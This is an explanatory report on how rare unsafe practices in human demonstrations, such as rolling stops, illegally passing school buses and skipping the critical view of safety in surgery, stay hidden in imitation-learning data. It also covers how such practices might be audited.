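# Rare unsafe practices in human demonstration data: how they stay hidden, what trained policies do with them, and how to find them

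## What is a latent hazard in demonstration data?

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying records of people doing it. Developers use it for cars, surgical robots and software agents that write code. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), showing a robot what to do can be easier, cheaper or safer than programming every action or letting the robot experiment. But people who are good at a task still do parts of it unsafely, and if an unsafe habit has never hurt anyone, the records of it look like records of good work. A machine that learns from those records may pick up the habit along with the skill.

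A demonstration is one recording of a person doing a task, such as thirty seconds of driving or one session of fixing a bug. It pairs what the person could observe at each moment with the action they took. Training on demonstrations produces a policy, which maps an observation to an action.

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the whole problem as prediction. Given the recorded observation, the policy should predict the recorded action. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write the quantity that training minimises as

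$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded pairs, $s$ is the state the person faced, $a$ is the action they took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns to that action. Minimizing $L$ makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under the policy. With enough data, this means matching the demonstrators' action probabilities in each state they visited.

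The behaviour cloning loss for an action doesn't depend on what happened next. It would be the same whether the action led to a crash two seconds later or a lucky escape. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which optimises rewards for outcomes instead of fitting the actions themselves.

### Hazard without harm

A latent hazard is a recorded practice that raises the chance of serious harm but caused no visible harm in that recording. For example, a driver might roll through a stop sign at a junction where a hedge hides the crossing road. Nothing is coming, so the clip shows the car crossing without a collision.

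Safety engineers distinguish between harm and hazard. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of slides on a method for finding hazards, defines a hazard more strictly, as a state that will lead to an accident under a particular set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings. At the junction, the worst case is a cyclist behind the hedge. The driver controls whether to stop but not whether a cyclist is there, so a clip that ends without an accident is poor evidence that the driving was safe.

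"Raises the chance" implies a comparison with something else the driver could have done. All driving carries some risk, and the ISO/IEC guide warns against reading "safe" as "free from every hazard". The rolling stop is a hazard because the driver could have stopped fully, which would have taken a couple of seconds longer and been clearly less dangerous.

The word "latent" comes from accident research. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hole in one slice normally causes no accident unless the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Latent conditions are "resident pathogens" introduced by the decisions of designers, builders,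 procedure writers and managers. They can lie dormant for years, but people can also find and remedy them before anyone gets hurt, which is the reason to search training data in advance.

Rolling through a stop sign is an active failure in Reason's classification, because the driver commits it directly and its effect on safety lasts only seconds. Once a developer trains a policy on a clip of it, the act becomes part of the policy's design, and any weakness it leaves is present in every car that runs the policy until somebody removes it. Such a weakness is much closer to a latent condition, so the term "latent" fits the act better as training data than as a driving error.

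### What it can be mistaken for

Other defects in training data look similar to latent hazards but need different remedies. Sensor noise is the easiest to distinguish. *Physical AI* contrasts a frozen camera, which corrupts the record, with a dropped cup, which leaves a valid record of a failure. It recommends checking that a record is intact before judging its outcome, and labeling integrity, task outcome and who was in control separately. The rolling stop passes all of these checks because the sensors worked, the car got across, and a competent human was driving.

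A demonstration can be clumsy without being hazardous, as when a driver brakes twice before coming to a full stop. Belkhale and colleagues explain that such pauses and jitters still matter to developers because they make the demonstrator's actions harder to predict, so the policy drifts further from them. A latent hazard can be easy to learn if, for example, most drivers roll through the junction in the same smooth way. Belkhale and colleagues also consider a faster demonstration better, other things being equal, since fewer steps leave less room for errors to build up. By those measures, the rolling stop is better data than the full stop. They define quality by how closely the policy keeps to the states that demonstrators visited, without considering whether those states are safe.

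Demonstration data can also lack some situations entirely. A small error takes the policy into a state that no demonstrator visited, its next action is worse, and the errors compound. Data from the missing states can help, and *Physical AI* describes an algorithm called DAgger that collects it by asking experts to label the states the policy reaches on its own. This does little for a latent hazard, because the situation is already in the data and the problem is what people do in it. Drivers who habitually roll through hidden junctions would presumably label additional examples the same way.

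In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately inserts or alters records so that the policy misbehaves on a cue the attacker chose. In the hedge example, nobody planted the habit. Many drivers developed it separately, so its records vary as ordinary driving does, and there is no foreign file to trace. This difference matters when reading experiments, because researchers often plant faults themselves so that they know where the faults are. A detector that finds a thousand near-identical planted faults may do worse on a habit that a thousand drivers each perform a little differently.

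### A rule broken for a good reason

The definition deliberately does not mention rules. For example, a driver might cross a solid white line to get round a broken-down van. Britain's Highway Code, as given in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, generally forbids crossing when the nearer of two white lines is solid, but allows it for passing a stationary vehicle if crossing is necessary and the road is clear. It also makes an exception for overtaking a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less.

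Two clips each show a car crossing a solid line to pass a van and carrying on unharmed, but they differ in how far the driver could see. The crossing is a latent hazard if the driver pulls out just before a blind bend, but not if the driver can see a long stretch of empty road, because then waiting behind the van would not have been clearly safer.

Software can express this kind of exception. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of legal rules in automated driving, describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that uses this case. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an added layer permits cautiously crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle. The framework writes both in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time, so a monitor can check whether a crossing occurred and whether it was justified.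 The monitor still depends on what was recorded. If the driver leaned over to look past the van but the camera didn't move, the clip may not show whether the road was clear.

Conversely, a practice may be legal and still be a latent hazard, such as driving at the speed limit past a row of parked vans while children play on the pavement. A list of broken rules will therefore miss some latent hazards and include some practices that aren't hazards. Careful drivers would also disagree about some sight distances between those of the open road and the blind bend. Settling those cases requires an estimate of how likely harm was, as well as the definition.

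### Two rates

How common is an unsafe practice? There are two reasonable answers, and they can be hundreds of times apart. The overall rate is the share of all records that show the practice. The within-situation rate is the share of records of the relevant situation that show it. They are linked by a simple product:

overall rate = frequency of the situation × within-situation rate

Suppose a developer has one million driving clips. The hidden junction appears in 0.2% of them, drivers roll through it in 60% of those clips, and one in every 10,000 rolling stops leads to harm. These figures are illustrative.

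| Quantity | Working | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clips showing the situation | 0.2% of 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Clips showing the unsafe action | 60% of 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Overall rate | 0.2% × 60% | 0.12% |
| Expected harms in the data | 1,200 ÷ 10,000 | 0.12 |
| Chance that the data show no harm | (1 − 1/10,000)^1,200 | about 89% |

The policy's action probabilities are conditional on what it observes, so an overall rate of 0.12% doesn't mean the rest of a large dataset will outweigh the unsafe action. At a hidden junction, the most relevant records are the 2,000 clips of hidden junctions, and in most of those the demonstrator takes the unsafe action rather than stopping fully.

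The last row of the table shows that the dataset would contain no harm 89% of the time. A harmless practice would give the same result every time, so finding no harm in the data is only weak evidence that the practice is safe. Even if the practice were ten times as dangerous, the data would still contain no harm about 30% of the time. The developer would need roughly 8.3 million clips to expect a single harm, but a large fleet covers that much driving quickly. If a policy made rolling stops as often as people do, and they led to harm as rarely, a billion stretches of driving as long as these clips would include about 1.2 million rolling stops and 120 harms.

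The ISO/IEC guide similarly divides the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The example fits this division only loosely, because its one-in-10,000 figure covers both whether a cyclist turns up and whether somebody brakes in time. The figure also depends on how quickly the people in the recordings react, so it would be different for a policy with slower or faster reactions.

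The within-situation rate depends on how broadly the auditor defines the situation. Suppose stop signs of every kind appear in 4% of the clips, or 40,000. The same 1,200 clips are 3% of those, which looks like an occasional lapse, but 60% of the clips with hidden junctions, which looks like the local custom. The overall rate is 0.12% either way.

### Why competent work hides it

Latent hazards stay hidden mostly because the demonstrations that contain them succeed. Belkhale and colleagues assume a dataset of "successful demonstrations" in their formal account, and *Physical AI* cites MimicGen, a system that generates robot demonstrations and keeps the successful ones for behaviour cloning. Filtering for success removes dropped cups and failed grasps. Applied to the driving clips, it would keep every rolling stop that ended well. In the unlikely event of a collision, it would remove the only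 clip that showed the danger.

Human reviewers may also overlook a hazard because the task ended well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had students judge medical decisions and gambles after learning how they turned out. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would ease his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants learned that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all of them rated the decision to operate. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations,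 though with a wide margin of error. These were online participants reading a paragraph, so the effect may differ in size for professionals watching video. It is still a concern, because nearly every clip that reaches a reviewer has ended well.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that close calls often reinforce unsafe practices, because managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards. Many latent hazards do not produce a near miss at all. When the road behind the hedge is empty, there is no swerve or hard braking for anyone to notice.

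Reviewers may also share the habit. The best-known account of how this happens comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets failed, and NASA had been finding O-ring damage on earlier flights for years. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls setting out to study misconduct. She checked the inquiry's three most controversial reported violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions complied with the rules. She then reconstructed the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985 and found that engineers repeatedly identified damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and redefined it as an acceptable risk. When the next mission succeeded, the decision became a precedent for flying with damage again. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

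Reviews did not break the pattern. Managers and engineers had the same professional training and made these decisions together. The warning signs were mixed or weak, and once damage became frequent, they came to see it as routine. Engineers brought thick packages of charts to the lowest tier of the pre-flight review and argued for a day, but by the top tier this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan found much the same history behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later, this time with foam debris, and wrote in *System Effects* that the belief in safety was "repeatedly reinforced by the safe return of each mission".

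Each uneventful crossing in a driving log makes rolling through the junction seem acceptable, just as each safe shuttle return made the erosion seem acceptable. The person labelling the clip probably drives too, and may well roll through the same kind of junction on the way to work. The practice is harder to trace in a driving log than it was at NASA, where engineers noticed and analysed the erosion before accepting it and left records that Vaughan could study. A driving log doesn't record whether the driver considered stopping, and the reviewer sees the practice only after it has come to look normal.

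## What unsafe practices do driving logs record?

A reviewer who rolls through stop signs may see nothing wrong in a clip of someone else doing it. Software can partly avoid this problem by checking measurements against fixed limits. A driving log records the position of each tracked road user several times a second, so a program can calculate how fast each one went and how close it came to the others, then flag any value past the limit.

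In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) defined nine measures of risky or illegal driving and applied them to about 71 million road users in four datasets. Cars with sensors recorded three of the datasets (Lyft, nuPlan and Argoverse 2), and drones filmed the fourth, DeepUrban. The group, most of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, cut the recordings into 11-second scenes.

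Time to collision is the measure closest to actual danger. It is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if each stayed on its path and kept its current acceleration. A car travelling at a constant 10 m/s (36 km/h), 15 metres behind a stationary van, would reach the van in 1.5 seconds. If the driver is already braking at 4 m/s², the car will stop after 12.5 metres, so no collision is predicted. Other researchers have proposed danger limits between 1.5 and 4 seconds, and Kurenkov and colleagues chose 2 seconds to flag only the most critical cases.

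The table gives the share of road users past each limit. The figures for Lyft, nuPlan and Argoverse 2 are for their training sets.

| Measure and limit | Lyft | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 | DeepUrban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road users | 40.9 million | 12.9 million | 8.1 million | 0.9 million |
| Speed above 14 m/s | 4.48% | 1.32% | 6.32% | 3.01% |
| Acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² | 9.57% | 1.32% | 11.66% | 0.00% |
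| Time to collision under 2 s | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Under 1.5 m from a pedestrian at a crossing | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Under 1.5 m sideways from a bicycle | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Over a solid line | 0.16% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.04% |

Many of the flags in this table don't correspond to anything a driver did wrong, so the counts can't be taken at face value. The table flags about 34,000 road users in the Argoverse 2 training set as coming within two seconds of a collision, and it makes driving there look far more dangerous than in nuPlan.

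### Flags that are not hazards

The fastest vehicles in the Lyft data appear to travel at nearly 100 m/s, or 360 km/h. Kurenkov and colleagues attribute this to noise. They also found Lyft vehicles more than 3 metres over a solid line, probably because the software had recorded their size or heading wrongly. A wrong heading can make a car appear to cross a line it never touched.

The acceleration figures are also hard to believe. They imply that more than one in nine road users in Argoverse 2 braked or sped up hard enough to risk discomfort or even whiplash, while the drone recordings contain almost no such cases. Much of the gap probably comes from how the program calculates acceleration. It calculates speed from the change in position between frames, then acceleration from the change in speed, and each step magnifies small errors. At ten frames a second, misplacing a car by 3 centimetres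 in a single frame creates a false acceleration of 6 m/s².

The speed flags have a different flaw, because Kurenkov and colleagues applied one limit, 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), to every road. They chose that limit because it is roughly the urban limit in the United States and Germany. It flags cars driving at a legal 70 km/h on a main road and misses cars driving at 45 km/h past a school at closing time.

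Any overlap between the outer tyre and a solid line counts, even when the crossing is justified, such as to pass a broken-down van. The rate also depends heavily on which recordings are included. In nuPlan, it is 0.88% for the training set and 1.76% for the validation set, which developers hold back to check a model.

The time-to-collision flags are probably the most useful to an auditor, although they need checking too. Kurenkov and colleagues interpret the high Argoverse 2 figure as a distinct pattern of driving, but tracking errors could account for some of it. If the software wrongly recorded two cars as overlapping, their time to collision would be almost zero.

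Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering the noisier datasets thoroughly before training. This makes rare hazards harder to find, because a filter that removes extreme values will remove real near misses along with impossible values. Telling them apart usually requires checking the original video.

The nine measures also omit stop signs, red lights and stopped school buses, so a driver could roll through a stop sign in any of the datasets without being flagged.

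### Rates within the situation

The percentages in the table are out of all road users, including those who never came near a bicycle or a crossing. Only 0.01% of road users in nuPlan and Argoverse 2 were flagged for being too close to a bicycle. Yet in every dataset except Lyft, at least a quarter of the sideways distances that Kurenkov and colleagues measured between vehicles and bicycles were under 1.5 metres. Some of those vehicles were presumably waiting harmlessly beside a cyclist at a light, and the German rule behind the 1.5-metre limit applies to overtaking. Even so, an auditor who saw only the 0.01% would badly underestimate how often drivers come close to cyclists.

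In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways into formal logic, specifying when each rule applies and what behaviour it then requires. They replayed recordings from one merging site in Germany and one in China, and measured violation rates both over the whole recording and over only the time when each rule applied.

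The two counts differ most for lane changes. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left too little space for the vehicle behind, but these violations make up very little of the total recording time because lane changes themselves take up so little of it. Drivers also followed the vehicle ahead too closely about 8% of the time at the German site and 4% at the Chinese one. Where a lane ended and drivers should have merged alternately, about 1% of vehicles in Germany and over 2% in China broke the rule.

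These rates depend on how the researchers turned vague legal wording into numbers. Esterle and colleagues allowed one second for a driver to react when calculating a safe following distance, and found many more violations than an earlier study that left out reaction time. They also used the recordings to find mistakes in their own rules, reasoning that if nearly everyone seems to break a rule, it is probably written wrongly. That assumption is sensible for debugging but risky for an audit, because nearly everyone may also share a bad habit.

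American data show a similar pattern for following distance. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) analysed Waymo's open motion dataset, which contains over 100,000 20-second segments from six US cities. They scored each driver against the common advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front, giving 1 for a gap of three seconds or more and 0.5 for a gap of a second and a half. Slightly over half of drivers kept the full three-second gap throughout, and about a fifth averaged below 0.75.

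Drivers kept closer to speed limits. More than 60% stayed within the limit, and few went more than a third over it. Bogdoll and colleagues had excluded vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit, so these figures are for traffic that was free to speed. The lowest distance scores again included perception errors, mostly overlapping vehicles. An auditor who reviews a log in order of apparent danger should expect to see many of these errors first.

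These faults occurred naturally rather than being planted by researchers, so the studies are more relevant to latent hazards than most experiments on training data. However, close following and mild speeding are common, so their rates are weak evidence about practices that arise only in unusual situations.

### Stop signs and school buses

Most of the available rates for rolling stops and school-bus violations come from people observing traffic. The evidence on stop signs is thin. Streetsblog Chicago's *More Video Showing Drivers Are No More Likely to Stop at Signs* (2016) reports that 39 of 61 drivers (64%) failed to stop completely in a video of one four-way stop on one Monday evening. This informal count is too small to represent drivers in general.

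Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* is more recent and much larger. The advocacy group used cameras and AI to watch 37 stop signs, 104 yield signs and 82 traffic lights. *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* reports a projected 200,000 violations a day at those sites. That total combines rolling stops with speeding, phone use, missing seatbelts and other offences, so it doesn't give a rate for any one of them.

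Illegal passing of school buses is better counted nationally. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. According to School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026), 101,334 bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes on a single day in the 2025–26 school year. That is 0.55 per bus, the lowest rate since the survey began in 2011, and projects to about 38 million passes a year nationwide.

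The rate varies a lot by state. Texas drivers reported 1.3 passes per bus on one day in April 2024, according to TexEdNews' *Survey*. In Washington, 3,419 drivers reported 960 passes in the 2026 survey, or 0.28 per driver, according to *School Buses Are Back* (2026), a notice from the state's education office, OSPI. A developer who records in Texas may therefore collect several times as many examples per bus as one who records in Washington.

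None of these figures is a within-situation rate, because the survey doesn't count the drivers who stopped. Michael Hout, a researcher at New Mexico State University, makes this criticism in School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease Still Too Many*, and adds that bus drivers will make some errors in their own counts. Suppose a bus makes 40 stops a day and meets two other vehicles at each. Then 0.55 passes a day would mean that about 0.7% of drivers passed illegally. If those guesses are roughly right, illegally passing a stopped school bus is rare even among drivers who meet one, whereas most drivers may roll through stop signs.

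### Whose driving does a policy copy?

Imitation learning for cars has traditionally copied only the driver of the recording car. Developers often employ trained drivers for this, and those drivers know that somebody may review their work. The people in the surrounding traffic have had no such training. Kurenkov and colleagues counted all road users together, so their rates are a poor guide to a dataset that contains only the recording cars' actions. When a developer gathers data from customers' cars, ordinary drivers are at the wheel of the recording cars too.

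Some methods deliberately copy the surrounding cars. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, point out that a recording car waiting at a red light provides little to learn from, while the cars around it may be turning, merging or giving way. They pick one of those cars, redraw the scene from its position, and add its path to the training data as if it were another expert demonstration. They consider only cars that stay visible and within 50 metres throughout, and favour those that change direction most.

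They tested this with PLUTO, a driving planner, on difficult simulated scenes from nuPlan. With 10,000 training scenarios, their best version raised the overall score from 62.0 to 72.5 out of 100. With 100,000, the overall score rose from 74.8 to 77.4, and the score for avoiding collisions rose from 91.2 to 93.8. So by these measures, copying ordinary drivers made the policy better overall and safer. The choice of cars mattered when data was scarce. With only 1,000 scenarios, picking surrounding cars at random cut the score from 58.6 to 49.6.

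A policy can score better and still have learned new bad habits. Sonmez and colleagues report five score components: collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, comfort and progress. A policy that had learned to roll through empty junctions would lose nothing on the first four and might gain on progress. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cars they copy may be driving unsafely, and suggest filtering out such drivers in future work.

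Their selection rule would also oversample hazards that happen during turns and undersample those on straight roads, with no general tendency to add or remove unsafe driving. It would seldom pick a driver who goes straight past a stopped school bus, because the car barely changes direction. A driver who rolls through a stop sign while turning right changes direction by 90 degrees and would be a strong candidate.

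Copying another car also pairs its driver's actions with a view the driver never had, because the log contains what the recording car's sensors detected. The driver may have slowed for a child whom the sensors couldn't detect, or gone ahead because a parked lorry hid a cyclist whom the sensors did detect.

### Six vehicles pass a school bus in Austin

A single recording could pick up many unsafe examples, as the events of one morning in Texas show. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes that morning in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

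At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two lanes in each direction, with no barrier between the two directions. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms. A driverless Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

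The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who was advising the car from Michigan. While it waited, a fourth passenger vehicle passed the bus. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and a passenger vehicle behind it did the same. In total, the Waymo and five passenger vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

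Any sensor-equipped car waiting in that street could have recorded five passenger vehicles passing the bus without harm. A method that copies surrounding traffic could treat each pass as a demonstration, and a filter for successful driving would keep all five. The remote assistant's answer is also a human record, and if a company used such answers to train its software to recognise active school buses, the wrong "No" would become a wrong label.

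The Waymo stopped correctly and moved off only after a person gave it wrong information, so its behaviour shouldn't be treated as a case of copying bad drivers. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

Waymo had already recalled its software over earlier incidents of this type, which had a different cause according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

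The incidents continued, and by 1 December 2025 Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, a school district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

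Waymo attributes the recalled behaviour to a design feature and a change in prediction, and doesn't blame training data. Unless investigators find otherwise, the case is evidence that human drivers produce many examples of this hazard, and that a driverless car can commit the same violation for different reasons.

### A rolling stop that engineers wrote

Tesla's cars did reproduce a human habit, but because engineers programmed it. In October 2020 the company released a "rolling stop" function to a limited group of customers testing its Full Self-Driving software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that all had to hold before a car would use it:

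- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function, but in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, it decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the letter acknowledging the recall, explains that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

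As specified, the programmed version was more cautious than many human drivers. The visibility condition should have ruled it out at a junction where a hedge hides the crossing road, if the car judged visibility correctly. Anyone with access to the conditions could read and dispute each one, and Tesla could disable the whole function with a software update.

If a policy learned rolling stops from drivers, its developer would have no such list. The developer might not know the habit existed, and couldn't look up the speed or visibility at which it applied. The policy might roll at 5 mph through both open junctions and ones with a blocked view, and the developer would have to test it at both to find out.

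## What unsafe practices do surgical and clinical records contain?

Surgeons have a written set of conditions for the riskiest moment of gallbladder removal, a very common operation. A camera inside the patient films the operation, so researchers can review the video and check whether the surgeon met those conditions before cutting.

The gallbladder stores bile and sits under the liver. To remove it, the surgeon clips and cuts two small tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile in and out, and the cystic artery, which supplies blood. The main bile duct runs close by and can look like the cystic duct. If the surgeon cuts the main duct by mistake, the patient may need a complex repair.

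### The critical view of safety

In the 1990s the surgeon Steven Strasberg proposed a check against this mistake, called the critical view of safety. Before cutting anything, the surgeon should have done three things:

- cleared the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the liver's own duct and the liver's lower edge, of everything except the cystic duct and artery
- separated the bottom third of the gallbladder from the liver, exposing the surface behind it (the cystic plate)
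- confirmed that two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder

Reviewers usually give each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points and count a total of 5 or 6 as adequate.

Skipping the critical view of safety usually ends well because the tube that looks like the cystic duct usually is the cystic duct. *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety in 283 laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Grüter, Daams and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate of bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder removal at around 0.5%. *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system* cites an analysis of 307,788 cases in which the rate fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review, gives 0.4% for planned operations and 0.8% for emergencies, and only a minority of those injuries are major. *Patient Complexity and Bile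 Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports a rate of 0.72% for robot-assisted operations, about three times the rate for ordinary keyhole surgery. At 0.22%, a surgeon would average one injury in about 450 operations, so a shortcut could easily come to feel safe.

It is harder to say how much the view reduces the risk. Retrospective studies report very few injuries among patients whose surgeons achieved it. But inflammation and unusual anatomy make the view harder to achieve and probably make injury more likely, so the injury rate may be low partly because these patients were easier to operate on.

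### How often surgeons achieve it

For *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022) collected 169 videos from 124 surgeons at a competition in Sichuan, China. Nine operations went straight to a fallback procedure, which left 160 to score. Software scored the videos and three experts corrected the scores. Surgeons achieved the critical view of safety in 18 of 99 operations without serious inflammation and 6 of 61 with it.

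The surgeons had chosen to enter these videos because they thought them good. A developer who asked experienced surgeons for their best recordings could easily get a similar collection. Yet surgeons did not achieve the view in 136 of the 160 operations. Six operations switched to a fallback procedure partway through, so in at least 130 the surgeon continued without an adequate view. If each of those 130 had a 0.5% chance of injury, there would be about a 50% chance that none of them resulted in one.

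Many of the surgeons did not know what they were leaving out. Of the 105 who answered a questionnaire, 81% chose the right general description of the critical view, but only five picked out its three criteria without a mistake. About three quarters said they routinely checked the two structures entering the gallbladder, but only a quarter said they routinely exposed the cystic plate. If these surgeons had labeled each other's videos, they would have missed much of the problem.

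Other groups report much higher rates. Grüter and colleagues had surgeons score full-length videos from a Dutch hospital group. *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety* (Alnoor, Obadiel and colleagues, 2024) followed patients in Yemen. *Critical View of Safety* reports on 309 consecutive patients of one surgeon.

| Source | Operations | Basis for the score | View achieved |
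| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues, little or no inflammation | 99 | Video, software corrected by experts | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues, inflamed | 61 | Video, software corrected by experts | 10% |
| Alnoor and colleagues | 97 | Strasberg's criteria | 32% |
| Grüter and colleagues | 283 | Video, surgeons' scores | 53% |
| *Critical View of Safety* | 309 | Photographs, scored by the operating surgeon and later by specialists | 80% |

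Very low figures also appear outside Sichuan. In an American audit cited by Jin and colleagues, 9% of 1,051 videos from 31 surgeons met all three criteria. These studies differ in their patients, their surgeons and the evidence that reviewers used. A photograph shows only the moment the surgeon chose to record. Written notes are weaker evidence still, and *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety*, which relied on them, warns that its results may partly reflect how surgeons write up their operations. An audit of training data should therefore score the video itself.

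A surgeon with good technique may still fail to obtain the critical view of safety. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, point out that difficult anatomy or disease can make the view impossible, and that surgeons then need to recognise this and switch to another strategy. The latent hazard is cutting the duct or artery without the view when the surgeon could have obtained it or used a safer fallback. The video may not show whether either option was available.

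By these counts the practice is common, at least among the surgeons studied. The fault occurred naturally, but it is better evidence of how an unsafe practice stays hidden than of how to find a rare one.

### When experts disagree

The reliability of labels for unsafe technique depends on the people who assign them. Grüter and colleagues had one surgeon and one resident (a surgeon in training) score each of their 283 videos, and no one scored their own operation. In 82 videos (29%), the two raters disagreed on whether the view was adequate.

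Chance accounts for much of the agreement on the other 71%. The surgeons passed 53% of the videos and the residents 45%, and two people passing videos at random at those rates would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is about 0.42.

The residents were stricter than the surgeons. They failed 52 of the 150 videos that surgeons had passed, and passed 30 of the 133 that surgeons had failed. Grüter and colleagues treat the surgeons' scores as the gold standard, but they didn't have a second surgeon score each video, so we don't know how often two surgeons would have disagreed.

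Agreement also varied by criterion, with reliability scores ranging from 0.50 out of 1 for clearing the triangle to 0.72 for the two structures entering the gallbladder. These scores are for the average of two raters, so a single rater's label would be less reliable. The raters had no training in the scoring tool, and Grüter and colleagues think training might have helped.

An auditor can correct an estimated rate for imperfect raters, but it is harder to decide what to do with one video when two qualified people disagree about it. A video-reading model trained on either person's labels would learn that person's standard.

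### Errors on the practice bench

Surgical robots record instrument movements as well as video, which allows a finer search for errors. For years researchers relied on JIGSAWS, a set of recordings of eight surgeons with varying experience doing practice tasks on the da Vinci robot. In *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments*, Hutchinson, Li and colleagues (2021) studied two of the tasks, stitching fabric and passing a needle through rings. They split each recording into gestures, such as pushing the needle through or pulling the thread, and two or three reviewers checked every clip.

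| Error | Stitching | Needle passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several attempts, or needle pushed off its curve | 156 | 99 |
| Instrument out of the camera's view | 154 | 61 |
| Needle held at the wrong place or angle | 75 | 10 |
| Needle dropped | 3 | 3 |
| Gestures with at least one error | 345 of 750 (46%) | 159 of 513 (31%) |

Nearly half of the stitching gestures contained an error, but most of these errors are poor examples of latent hazards. Needing several attempts to grasp a needle, for example, is clumsy but visible. Instruments went out of view mostly while surgeons pulled the thread. The surgeons couldn't move the camera during these trials, but Hutchinson and colleagues note that a different pulling technique would have kept the instruments in sight.

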